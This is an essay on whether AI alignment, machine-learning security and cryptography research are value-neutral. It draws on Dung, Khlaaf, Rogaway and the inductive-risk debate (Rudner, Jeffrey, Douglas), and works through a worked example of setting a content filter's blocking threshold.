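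Values can even affect general claims about which techniques work. Suppose someone thinks long, careful answers help people more than they realise, because such answers are rewarding but take effort to read. This person will think that users' ratings are a poor guide to helpfulness, and that training on them therefore achieves less than the developers report. The person and the developers could agree on every rating in the dataset and still disagree about whether the method works.

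Dung uses the 2022 Anthropic paper as a test case. In it, Bai and colleagues acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to determine which behaviour is preferable, but thought that crowdworkers' judgements were sufficient for exploring "technical alignment". Dung objects that, after using the workers' choices to represent harmlessness, they discuss the results without mentioning that someone might reasonably reject this value assumption, and state their main claims without making them conditional on it.

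Dung doesn't say that all alignment research is like this. Research on the inner workings of very simple systems may involve few values, and much of machine learning, such as improving the accuracy of image recognition, involves no mixed claims.

A claim about technical alignment alone, such as that the CoastRunners agent failed, is a further exception. It need not be a mixed claim, because what designers want is a fact about them. The argument is therefore strongest for research that measures harmlessness, fairness or safety, and weaker for research on whether a system follows an arbitrary instruction. But much published alignment research does use the ethical words, partly because these are the results that the public and regulators care about.

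### How often researchers state their definitions

Dung checked the abstracts of the empirical studies used as examples in the manuscript and found that none labelled any of its assumptions as ethical or normative. The sample is small, and according to the manuscript, only a comprehensive review could establish how common it is to leave such assumptions unlabelled.

Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers, including Anthropic's, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Two of the researchers then answered a list of questions about each paper. They found that although 90% of the papers treated values as measurable, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no specific group whose values the system should follow.

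These figures need some caution because the annotators agreed on whether a paper defines value only 75% of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.22 on a scale up to 1. A paper could also define harmlessness carefully without defining values. Still, it would take a very large error to reverse the overall finding. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) similarly found that definitions of value alignment across 172 papers varied widely and were often shallow or missing, even though they had selected papers partly for attempting a definition.

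Dung sees two dangers in leaving the values unstated. If the value assumptions are wrong, so may be the findings that depend on them. Researchers may also impose their own views about what chatbots should say on everyone else, under the appearance of neutral science. The manuscript makes several proposals:

- Researchers should state their most important value assumptions, especially controversial ones, and work out which of their results depend on them. Broad commitments to "ethical" AI don't count, because people who disagree about everything specific can all endorse them.
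- Ethicists and other outsiders should examine these assumptions as rigorously as researchers examine the technical work.
- Citizens' panels should discuss them too. A panel is a large, representative group of citizens who hear from experts and then deliberate together.
- Governments should fund more alignment research, since most of the leading work happens at a few companies that have commercial reasons to prefer some conclusions.

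The panels would only advise. Many people enter the field because of their ethical convictions, and Dung thinks a liberal society should leave them room to act on these, so public opinion should constrain research only modestly. That seems sensible, but it limits what the panels can achieve. Even if a panel decided that a chatbot may discuss lethal doses with nurses, a rater would still have to judge whether the person in a particular conversation sounds like a nurse.

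### Stating the definition as a condition

A defender of neutrality can accept this evidence about current papers and reply that researchers only need to write more carefully. The philosopher Uwe Peters made this kind of objection to Alexandrova. Researchers can put the value judgement into an "if" clause, as in "if the more harmful answer is the one these crowdworkers picked, then this training made the chatbot less harmful." People with opposed values could check that sentence and agree on whether it is true. Values would then influence only which definition researchers study, and nearly everyone accepts that values may influence the choice of topic.

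Dung's reply that alignment researchers don't consistently do this relies on a demanding standard. Besides saying how they measured harmlessness, researchers would have to identify the assumption as an ethical one, present their main results as depending on it, and mention that reasonable people might assume something else.

The two positions are compatible, since Peters argues about what research must contain and Dung about what it contains now. If both are right, research on harmlessness can be neutral in content but usually isn't. One famous paper suggests that making it neutral would take little effort. In that 2022 paper, quoted by Smart and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

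Careful wording has drawbacks, however. In Anthropic's case nobody wrote down what the workers meant by harm, so the "if" clause can only refer to whatever they had in mind. Another laboratory that wanted to repeat the experiment under the same definition would have to hope that its own workers shared it. Conditions also narrow the findings. "This method makes models less harmful" becomes a claim about one definition, and anyone who prefers another has to run the experiment again. Dung adds that if values enter at many points, stating all of them would produce an unmanageable number of conditions, so researchers should state only the assumptions that are both important and hard to settle. Choosing those assumptions, and the alternatives to mention, requires another value judgement. A defender of value-neutrality could reasonably put that judgement in the same category as the choice of topic.

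To act on a conditional finding, a regulator must decide whether the definition in its "if" clause is acceptable. Defenders of the value-free ideal want this, because it leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it and makes clear exactly what that person is deciding.

### Verifying a specification that someone else wrote

Engineers can separate themselves more completely from the definition of harm by taking it from outside. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to do this for advanced AI that has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely what must or must not happen. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

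The verifier's part is about as neutral in content as any safety work could be, because someone who finds the specification foolish can still check the proof and get the same answer. The guarantee is only as good as the world model, but that is a factual weakness rather than an ethical one. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees success in the real world with a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

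The ethical judgements are all in the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says the specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people would ideally decide by deliberating together. The proposal therefore accepts that safety depends on values and leaves the public to choose them. But a citizens' panel will state its criteria in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into logic. To prove that a system never causes harm to a person, engineers need formal definitions of both "harm" and "cause", and the paper acknowledges that neither is easy to formalise in general.

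A specification for a self-driving car might translate "avoid harm" into a rule that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or turn at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can test this rule exactly, but it doesn't protect a driver who is slightly over the speed limit, or a cyclist who is frightened but doesn't swerve. Perhaps speeding drivers should bear that risk themselves, but this is a judgement about fairness, and the person making it may be an engineer who just needed a precise rule.

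When an idea is too hard to write out, the proposal allows a specification to include a neural network that has learned it from examples. A proof could then show that a system almost never does anything the network classifies as harmful. But people would have to label the examples, so the specification would still depend on who labels them and what happens when the labellers disagree.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, think that formalisation can also hide a lack of agreement. They distinguish between not knowing people's norms and there being no settled norm. A system can learn whether drivers in a town usually stop for pedestrians by watching them. But if the town has never decided whether delivery robots or cyclists have priority on a shared path, watching won't help, and whoever writes the rule is creating the norm. Dobbe and colleagues borrow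 the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that none is better than the others. More calculation doesn't resolve such a choice, and it becomes political when groups with unequal power have a stake in it.

They conclude that developers need to keep listening to dissent after a system is in use and be ready to change the specification. This complicates the use of formal proof, because a proof about the old specification gives no assurance about the new one. But a precise specification also helps dissenters, who can object more easily to "2 metres per second squared" than to a company's promise that its cars drive safely.

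### Harm that follows from the intent

Both replies assume that safety means meeting some stated goal or definition. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, disagrees in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a report for the security company Trail of Bits. She points out that engineers already use the term "system requirement" for a statement of what the people behind a system want it to do, and she considers alignment with human values one such requirement. Safety is a separate matter, in her view, because a system can do harm by doing exactly what its designers intended.

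For example, a lender might want software that finds the customers least able to resist an expensive loan. Software that does this reliably is well aligned with the lender's goals but bad for the borrowers. Khlaaf argues that AI developers have treated safety as meeting the designers' intent, and have thereby excused themselves from considering harm to others. Developers with good intentions also need to look for such harm, because a complex system can meet their specification and still have effects that nobody explored.

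The rule about crossing lanes comes from Khlaaf's report, where it illustrates the difference between system and safety requirements. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement limits what the car may do to other people on the way. A verifier could check both, but only someone who had thought about the other drivers would have written the safety requirement.

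This is a serious problem for anyone who says that alignment researchers can leave ethics to the designer and still call the result safe. Researchers who leave ethics to the designer can truthfully say that they make systems do what their designers want, as long as they don't claim that this is safe. That position is consistent, but it claims less for alignment research than most people do.

Khlaaf's definition of safety also depends on value judgements. She defines it as preventing "undesirable or harmful" effects on a system's surroundings, and lists human lives, nature and monetary assets as the usual things to protect. An effect may be undesirable to some people but not to others. The lender's profits and the borrowers' savings are both monetary assets, so the definition can't determine whom to protect when the two conflict. Judgements of what is undesirable are open to the same criticism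 Khlaaf makes of alignment measures, which she calls "subjective at best".

Khlaaf's argument doesn't require the definition to be neutral, though. The definition is useful because it makes engineers consider people who had no part in writing the requirements. The methods she recommends also make the value judgements explicit. Safety engineers list a system's hazards and rate the severity and likelihood of each. In one of her examples, a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. The severity is rated "critical" and the likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Because the severity rating is written down, people who think it is too high or too low can challenge it.

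Khlaaf also wants developers to specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, because she considers it intractable to assess the safety of a general-purpose model across all its possible uses. Specifying these conditions makes some disagreements about harm easier to settle. For example, the lethal dose of a painkiller is routine information in software for hospital pharmacists but dangerous to tell an anonymous teenager. People who cannot agree on one rule for every chatbot might agree on both judgments.

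## Choosing what to protect and from whom

Khlaaf recommends stating the conditions in which a system will operate, and those conditions include who might deliberately try to make it fail. Safety engineers can often leave such people out because most accidents are unintentional, but security engineers have to decide which attackers to defend against, and that choice affects the rest of their work.

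### How a security analysis works

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to help doctors diagnose patients. Its engineers first write a threat model. In it they list the assets, such as the patients' records and the model itself, name an adversary, perhaps a thief who wants to sell the records, and state what the thief can do. They then choose defences and measure how many attacks still succeed.

*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) sorts adversaries by how much they know. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model, a "gray-box" attacker has partial knowledge, and a "black-box" attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs. A defence that works against a black-box attacker may fail against a white-box one, so a test result means little unless the engineers say which kind of attacker they assumed.

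The adversary's budget matters too. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) describes 2015 estimates of what it would take to break a common method for agreeing on secret keys over the internet. University researchers had enough computing power to break the weaker versions. Breaking a stronger version, widely considered secure, would have required hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so it protected users from ordinary criminals but perhaps not from a large state. Anyone who knows the mathematics can check the estimate, but users still have to decide whether they are worried about states.

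Engineers usually describe the goals of the analysis as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and only in authorised ways. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. None of these definitions depends on what the information is for. A charity and a drug cartel can keep their accounts confidential by the same method, and an engineer can test the method without approving of either. Security engineers therefore regard the three goals as neutral between owners.

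These definitions are not neutral between a system's owner and everybody else, because each depends on the word "authorised", and in practice the owner usually decides who is authorised. Even the owner's wishes may have little effect. A phone treats anyone who enters the right passcode as authorised, including a violent husband who has forced his wife to tell him the passcode to her phone.

### A face-recognition system at an airport and a protest

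Suppose a company sells software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. To test it, engineers film 1,000 people who are on the list and are trying to avoid recognition. The software misses 400 of them, so the attacks succeed 40% of the time. The engineers then harden the software, which means making it resist such attacks, and the success rate falls to 7%.

One customer installs the software at an airport to find people wanted for murder. Another uses it to identify people at an anti-government protest. If the lighting and disguises are similar, the 7% figure applies to both. A police chief and a protester could each repeat the test and agree on the result, and the protester might use it to estimate how often a disguise works.

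The report on the test will probably call everyone in a disguise an attacker. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) object to this usage in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Security engineers commonly use the word for anyone who interferes with a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which includes pro-democracy protesters and academics who want to examine the training data. The paper cites DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which announced a programme in 2019 to make machine learning safe and "incapable of being deceived". The announcement didn't say who the systems should be safe from or who might deceive them.

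The hardening serves whoever runs the system, which is a larger problem than the word "attacker." An engineer could argue that "attacker" implies no blame because it is a technical term for someone who breaks the owner's rules. The report is neutral in content under that definition, but the protester is now much easier to find, and changing the word to "person the owner wants to identify" wouldn't help them.

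Researchers do not always consider who that might be. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines 300 of the statements on social consequences that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required in 2020. Some authors listed technical results, such as greater robustness, but did not always explain what these would mean for society. Robustness could keep people safe in a self-driving car, as Nanayakkara and colleagues point out, but it could get people arrested in the case of the software at the protest.

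Chiodo, who teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, uses a similar comparison in class. Alice and Bob exchange encrypted messages, and the students work out that an eavesdropper, Eve, can read them. Chiodo asks whom they would tell. At first the students want to warn Alice and Bob. When they hear that Eve works for a law enforcement agency that suspects Alice and Bob of a crime, they want to help Eve. They change their minds again when they learn that the country has a questionable human rights record and that Alice and Bob are suspected dissidents. This is a teacher's account of a lesson, not an experiment, but the mathematics was the same each time and did not determine whom the students wanted to help.

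### Attacks that outsiders may need

Albert and colleagues extend the argument to other attacks, including membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. People could use it to learn whether a face-recognition company had used their photograph, which might help them sue. Tallam lists membership inference as a threat to privacy, because it could reveal whose confidential records a model had learned from. Both are right, since a defence that protects a hospital's patients from the technique would also obstruct a lawsuit by someone whose photograph a company took from the internet.

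Lending raises a similar problem. If a bank won't explain how its model decides who gets credit, attacking the model to extract information may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or gender. A law that gave a regulator access to the model would make such attacks less necessary, so the conflict is partly due to weak oversight rather than security itself.

Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on enough of them learn false associations. This fits Tallam's definition of data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data to corrupt what a model learns. A company that defends itself against poisoning therefore defends itself against these artists too. A robustness test can't show whether the company is resisting vandals or people protecting their own work,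 because that depends on whether it had any right to the pictures.

### What engineers could do about it

Albert and colleagues also describe how hardening might escalate. Protesters wear masks, so the state uses software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters turn to clothing and glasses designed to confuse it. Eventually the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit this may seem far-fetched. The scenario is also weak evidence against hardening, because the state adopts the more intrusive methods only after hardening has failed.

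Their recommendations are mostly for vendors, who should refuse customers with poor human rights records and should not help clients harden systems against people such as protesters. Vendors should also build in logs and ways to disable a system automatically when somebody misuses it. Someone who thinks security is neutral could accept most of this, since it restricts who gets the technique without changing the technique itself. But the state in the story uses a toolkit that the Chinese company Baidu had released, so it doesn't need a vendor's help. The logs could also backfire, because a record of attacks on a police system might identify protesters. Albert and colleagues don't expect much from voluntary measures, which have done little to stop authoritarian governments from abusing commercial spyware.

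### Rogaway on cryptography and power

Cryptographers had this argument earlier. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's communications the agency and its partners were collecting. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) accused his fellow cryptographers of treating their field as a politically neutral game while this surveillance went on. He argued that politics is about who has power and that cryptography "configures who can do what, from what", so cryptographic work is political even if the cryptographer only wants to solve puzzles. Rogaway calls this implicit politics, to distinguish it from activism.

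This definition of politics is so broad that the conclusion follows easily but means little, since nearly every useful technology changes what people can do. Rogaway's claims about particular tools are more interesting. He thinks ordinary encryption tends to favour ordinary people because it is cheap, easy to share and strong enough to keep out a government that lacks the key. This is not inevitable, since a film company can use encryption to control what customers do with a film they have paid for, and a government can require a copy of everyone's keys.

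Rogaway thinks other tools have the opposite tendency. Identity-based encryption conveniently lets people send a secret message using only the recipient's email address, but a central authority issues all the secret keys and could use them to read every message. Researchers usually call this authority the "private key generator" in technical papers, which Rogaway says makes it sound more like an algorithm than an organisation.

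His most disputed example is differential privacy, a way of answering questions about a database while hiding whether any one person is in it. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes your record. A randomised method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

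If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so your record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. Rogaway objects that this approach treats the owner of the database as honest and the people who query it as the adversary. He thinks the history of data breaches suggests that the main danger comes from owners and from whoever steals or secretly obtains the whole database. He adds that the approach assumes that someone should collect the data at all.

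Rogaway put this to Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, who replied that the roles are more flexible. The definition of differential privacy makes no assumption about who holds the data, he said. A company could treat its own analysts as the adversary. In the "local" version, people keep their own data and compute the answers together, so they don't have to trust a central owner. Rogaway answered that any real system has to store the data somewhere, and that efficiency, habit and the authorities' wish to hold data will almost always lead to a central database.

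Mironov's reply is correct about the formula, which has no term for an owner, so differential privacy is neutral in content. Rogaway's prediction is about the effects of differential privacy, which depend on how companies and governments use it, so the formula can't confirm or refute the prediction.

### Replies to Rogaway

Some readers doubted that cryptographers needed reminding of the moral implications of their work. Carboni (2015) wrote in *Cryptography is not a science currently*, a mailing list post, that they had been well aware of these implications ever since Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman criticised the short keys of DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) partly supports this. It describes a long tradition of debate about who should have strong encryption and whether the police should be able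 to read encrypted data. Rogaway also mentions Diffie and Hellman's criticism, but as a sign that the field used to be more political. He compared the ten most-cited papers that build on a 1981 proposal for untraceable email with the ten that build on a more mathematical paper from 1982, and found that no conference or journal appeared in both groups. Twenty papers are a small sample, but they fit his claim that research with openly political aims had moved out of mainstream cryptography.

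Computational Complexity's *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016) tended to agree with Rogaway, but asked whether the failure belonged to computer security in general or to the people who should have put good research into practice. Rogaway had urged researchers to accept money only from organisations that share their values. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Study group* (2016) suggested this might be "easier said than done" for people at the start of their careers.

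Rogaway also wanted researchers to spend less time on "crypto-for-crypto", work that helps neither commerce nor privacy. The blogger alinush, in *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, is sympathetic but doubts that anyone can recognise such work in advance. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that a statement is true without revealing why, could have looked like only a puzzle in 1986, but by 2025 they were important to private digital payments. Rogaway had also dismissed computing on encrypted data as speculative, but companies including Apple now use it. These examples weaken Rogaway's advice about choosing problems more than his claim that cryptography affects power. But if the effects of research are so hard to predict, a cryptographer who ignores them is less obviously negligent.

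### Whose threats researchers study

In *Crypto for the People (part 2)*, Kamara (2022) takes the criticism further and argues that cryptography research supports the powerful but not the disenfranchised. In an interview reported in Futurism's *Stepping Up*, Kamara explained that some adversaries threaten only marginalised groups, and that nobody investigates these adversaries. For instance, police databases of suspected gang members include many people by mistake, but very few computer scientists are ever listed in one.

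Some security researchers now try to correct this by starting with people instead of systems. In ordinary threat modelling, engineers are the experts and often work from standard catalogues of threats. In human-centred threat modelling, researchers ask people such as refugees or victims of domestic abuse what they fear and how they protect themselves. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), Usman, Zou and Zappala interviewed 23 researchers who work this way.

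Values influenced many of the researchers' choices. Those who worked closely with a community tended to mention care, humility and social justice, while those who studied particular technologies were more likely to mention autonomy, privacy or safety. Some chose a group for personal reasons. One had a relative with a disability, and a senior researcher said the lab's topics came partly from the communities its students cared about. Researchers also tended to avoid communities they didn't belong to or know well, so whose threats get studied depends partly on who becomes a researcher.

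Outsiders' values also matter. One researcher who worked with people the law often treats as criminals met scepticism from others who seemed to think that acknowledging threats to these people meant endorsing what they did. Some of the researchers were uneasy about their own influence. They didn't know whose idea of a better world was right, or worried that reviewers would reject a paper that mentioned values.

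These interviews can't show how security researchers in general think. Usman and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, all the participants were in North America or Europe, and people who choose this kind of work probably care more than most about social questions. A defender of the value-free ideal could also say that the values mainly affected the choice of topic, where nearly everyone accepts them.

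In security, however, the choice of topic has unusually direct consequences for the product. Engineers design defences against the adversaries in the threat model and test only the attacks they have thought of. If the threat model omits a violent husband who knows the passcode, a phone can pass every test and still expose his wife to him. Asking her is a good way to find the omission, but it isn't enough. Some people in these studies didn't know their smart televisions were connected to the internet, and researchers had to decide whether to tell participants about dangers they had not noticed. Usman and colleagues conclude that threat modelling needs both participants' experience and researchers' expertise.

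### Whether security comes before ethics

Any ethical aim in an AI system has to exist as data, code or numbers inside a model, so someone who can alter these can remove the aim. Tallam, who works at the University of California, Berkeley and for a security company, therefore calls security a "foundational prerequisite" for safety and ethics.

The chatbot filter shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the company spends a year asking nurses, toxicologists and bereaved families what the filter should block. If a stranger can then move the threshold from 0.8 to 1, the filter blocks nothing and the year was wasted. The same would be true if the company had chosen a much stricter or looser policy. People who disagree completely about the policy can therefore agree that strangers shouldn't be able to change it. Even people who dislike the policy need the company to control the filter, because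 otherwise pressing the company to improve it would be pointless.

Even people who oppose a system may want it to be secure. Someone who broke into the watch list at the protest could add innocent people to it or sell it to a stalker. Chiodo describes a real case of this kind of danger. For more than five years, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could exploit it. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to turn patients away. People who thought the NSA should never have had the tool were still worse off when the agency lost it. But the case also shows that making one party more secure can make another less secure, since the agency left everyone else's computers vulnerable to keep its tool.

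Security makes a system's good behaviour more reliable, but it isn't a precondition for it. No system is perfectly secure, and one that someone could tamper with may still behave well if nobody does. More security also has drawbacks. Tallam notes that explaining how a model works can help attackers, which gives companies a reason to explain less. People who care a great deal about openness may not think the added security is worth that loss.

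With these qualifications, security is useful to people with almost any values, much as money is. This comes close to Lacey's idea of neutrality and supports the claim that many security *techniques* are neutral in use. But it doesn't make a secured system neutral, because the system serves the values of whoever controls it, and securing it helps keep others from imposing theirs. A government and the protesters it watches both want their own phones and files to be secure, but each may hope that the other's are easy to break into.

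Tallam's argument also concerns a system already running, where protection from tampering does have to come first. During design, some value judgements come before protection, because engineers can't secure anything until somebody has said what the assets are and who is authorised to use them. Tallam includes companies' intellectual property among the assets, and treats copying a model by querying it as an attack. Albert and colleagues want outsiders to be able to learn how a secret credit model makes its decisions. Before engineers can secure that model, somebody has to decide whether a rejected applicant who tests it for racial bias is an intruder.

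## Setting thresholds when errors have unequal costs

After a company decides what its filter should stop, and from whom, it must decide how strong the evidence of misuse has to be before the filter blocks a request. At any threshold, the filter will refuse some nurses and help some poisoners. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether a scientist who chooses between errors like these is making an ethical judgement, and whether the scientist could leave the choice to someone else.

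### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that most arguments for values in science were weak, since many of them concerned only external decisions such as the choice of topic. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, proposed an argument about the science itself:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
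3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making ethical judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Few people dispute that evidence is always incomplete. Douglas (2009) writes in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* that a gap always remains between the evidence and the theory, however well the theory predicts. Rudner used factory inspections to illustrate how the certainty we require depends on the consequences of a mistake. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves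 the question in those terms.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Hempel agreed that values help determine how much evidence to demand, but insisted that they are not evidence. For example, the harm that poisoning would do doesn't make the drug any more likely to be toxic.

Rudner's claim is about what accepting a hypothesis involves, whether or not scientists think about it. Many of them use a 5% significance level out of habit, which means that if there is no effect, they will wrongly conclude there is one 5% of the time. They may never consider whether that is too many false alarms, but by using the 5% level they treat that rate as acceptable.

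### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that a scientist's job is to report how probable hypotheses are, not to accept or reject them. Suppose tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but too low for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch will give one of them bad advice. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet then throws away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide what to do.

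Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. Other difficulties he admitted included that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

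Rudner's objection seems less serious in practice than in logic. If an engineer reports that a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests when it catches 94%, the error will rarely matter much, but wrongly declaring the filter safe could do a lot of damage.

### A rule for blocking

Jeffrey's paper also gives a rule to the person who makes the decision. For each hypothesis, that person works out how much better the first action would be than the second if the hypothesis were true, and multiplies this by the hypothesis's probability. They then add the results and take the first action if the total is positive. Jeffrey's example is skating on Lake Carnegie. If the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the total is proportional to 4 − 1 = 3, so the person should skate.

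To apply the rule to the filter, let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, C_miss the cost of letting a dangerous request through, and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking a dangerous request saves C_miss, and blocking a harmless one loses C_block. The filter should therefore block when

p × C_miss − (1 − p) × C_block > 0,

which is the same as

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

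If blocking something safe is as bad as letting something dangerous through, the filter should block anything more likely than not to be dangerous. If letting something dangerous through is 99 times as bad, the filter should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

We can't tell what value judgement the filter's threshold of 0.8 reflects without knowing what its scores mean. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% probability of danger, then under the rule the threshold would suit only someone who thought a wrongful block four times as bad as a missed danger, and hardly anyone thinks that about nerve agents. But a classifier's score often isn't the probability of danger in real use. Suppose half the conversations in the training data were dangerous, and the scores were accurate probabilities for that mixture. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is dangerous, a score of 0.8 corresponds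 to a real probability of about 1 in 2,500. The same threshold would then suit someone who thought a missed danger about 2,500 times as bad as a wrongful block.

### A million requests

Suppose an improved filter receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. At setting A it catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks about 5,000 harmless requests. At setting B it catches 80 and wrongly blocks about 500.

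A stops 15 more dangerous requests than B but wrongly blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each extra dangerous request stopped. A is therefore better only if one miss is worse than about 300 wrongful blocks. The rule leads to the same result. Of the 4,515 requests that A blocks and B allows, 15, or 0.33%, are dangerous. For someone who thinks a miss is 300 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off is 1/301, which is also 0.33%.

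The total cost of each setting, counting one wrongful block as 1, depends on the ratio:

| One miss is as bad as | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrongful blocks | 5,500 | 2,500 |
| 300 wrongful blocks | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 1,000 wrongful blocks | 10,000 | 20,500 |

Researchers can't measure that ratio. They could find out how long a nurse spends looking elsewhere after a wrongful refusal, and perhaps estimate how often a missed request ends in a death, but they would still have to judge how many of the nurses' lost minutes are as bad as a death. The lost minutes and the deaths also fall on different people, and someone who thinks that small inconveniences can never add up to a death will reject any such ratio.

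Some comparisons don't need the ratio. If another setting caught 96 dangerous requests and wrongly blocked only 400, it would be better than both A and B for anyone who dislikes both errors.

### Publishing the whole curve

Engineers who want to follow Jeffrey's advice can leave the choice between A and B to someone else. They can test the filter at every threshold and publish a curve showing how many dangers it catches for each number of wrongful blocks. A hospital could then choose B for its pharmacists, while a company that runs a homework app for teenagers could choose A. A public chatbot may need one threshold for everybody, but a regulator or the company's board could set it.

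People who disagree about the cost ratio can still agree about the curve, and they can see who chose the point on it and object to that choice. Jeffrey's division of labour seems to work, at least for the threshold itself.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) answers Jeffrey by arguing that scientists risk error before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. People who later use the findings can't take account of these risks because they never hear of them, so scientists remain responsible for them.

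Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, and their slides of the rats' livers became central to regulation. Pathologists reclassified the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't readily agree, so they voted, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their count. Calling every borderline growth cancerous protects the public but may burden industry needlessly, while calling them all harmless spares industry but may put the public at risk. Researchers could normally reduce this problem by not telling the pathologists which rats had received which dose, but here the slides from the higher doses showed other liver damage, which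 revealed the dose.

In Douglas's view, values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but may not count as evidence. For example, a pathologist's support for strict regulation should not lead them to see tumours. Elliott and Richards report that some philosophers question whether this distinction holds up.

The filter's labels raise the same problem as the liver slides. Suppose 20 of the 100 "dangerous" requests are borderline, and another team of labellers would call them harmless. Setting A caught 16 of these 20 and 79 of the other 80. Setting B caught 4 of the 20 and 76 of the 80. By the second team's labels, A stops only 3 more dangerous requests than B and wrongly blocks 4,512 more harmless ones, so A is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about 1,500 wrongful blocks. Relabelling 20 requests in a million has made the break-even ratio five times as high, and someone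 who sees only the published curve can't know this.

Building the test set involves similar choices. A random sample of 10,000 real requests would contain about one that is dangerous, so the engineers have to collect or write most of the dangerous examples themselves. The curve, like other safety scores, depends on which examples they choose.

Engineers also influence which curves can be published. A classifier that blocked nothing would classify 999,900 of the million requests correctly, an accuracy of 99.99%. To get a useful filter, engineers may have to make errors on dangerous examples count for more during training. In choosing that weight, they provisionally set the cost ratio. One weight may produce a filter that does best when wrongful blocks must be rare, and another a filter that does best when misses must be rare. The engineers could publish both curves, but they can't train and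 test every possible filter, so whoever picks the point can choose only from the filters they tried.

Better methods and larger experiments would reduce both kinds of error, but larger experiments are expensive. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. Elliott and Richards point out that inductive risk matters less as uncertainty falls. If a filter caught 99 of the 100 dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 10 harmless ones, people would have little reason to disagree about where to set its threshold.

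### Betz's defence

Betz (2013) accepts in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists face many choices that evidence and logic don't settle. He doubts that each choice must rest on an ethical value, since a scientist could roll a die instead. But he considers Douglas's argument stronger, because it implies that nobody should roll a die over a decision that could hurt people.

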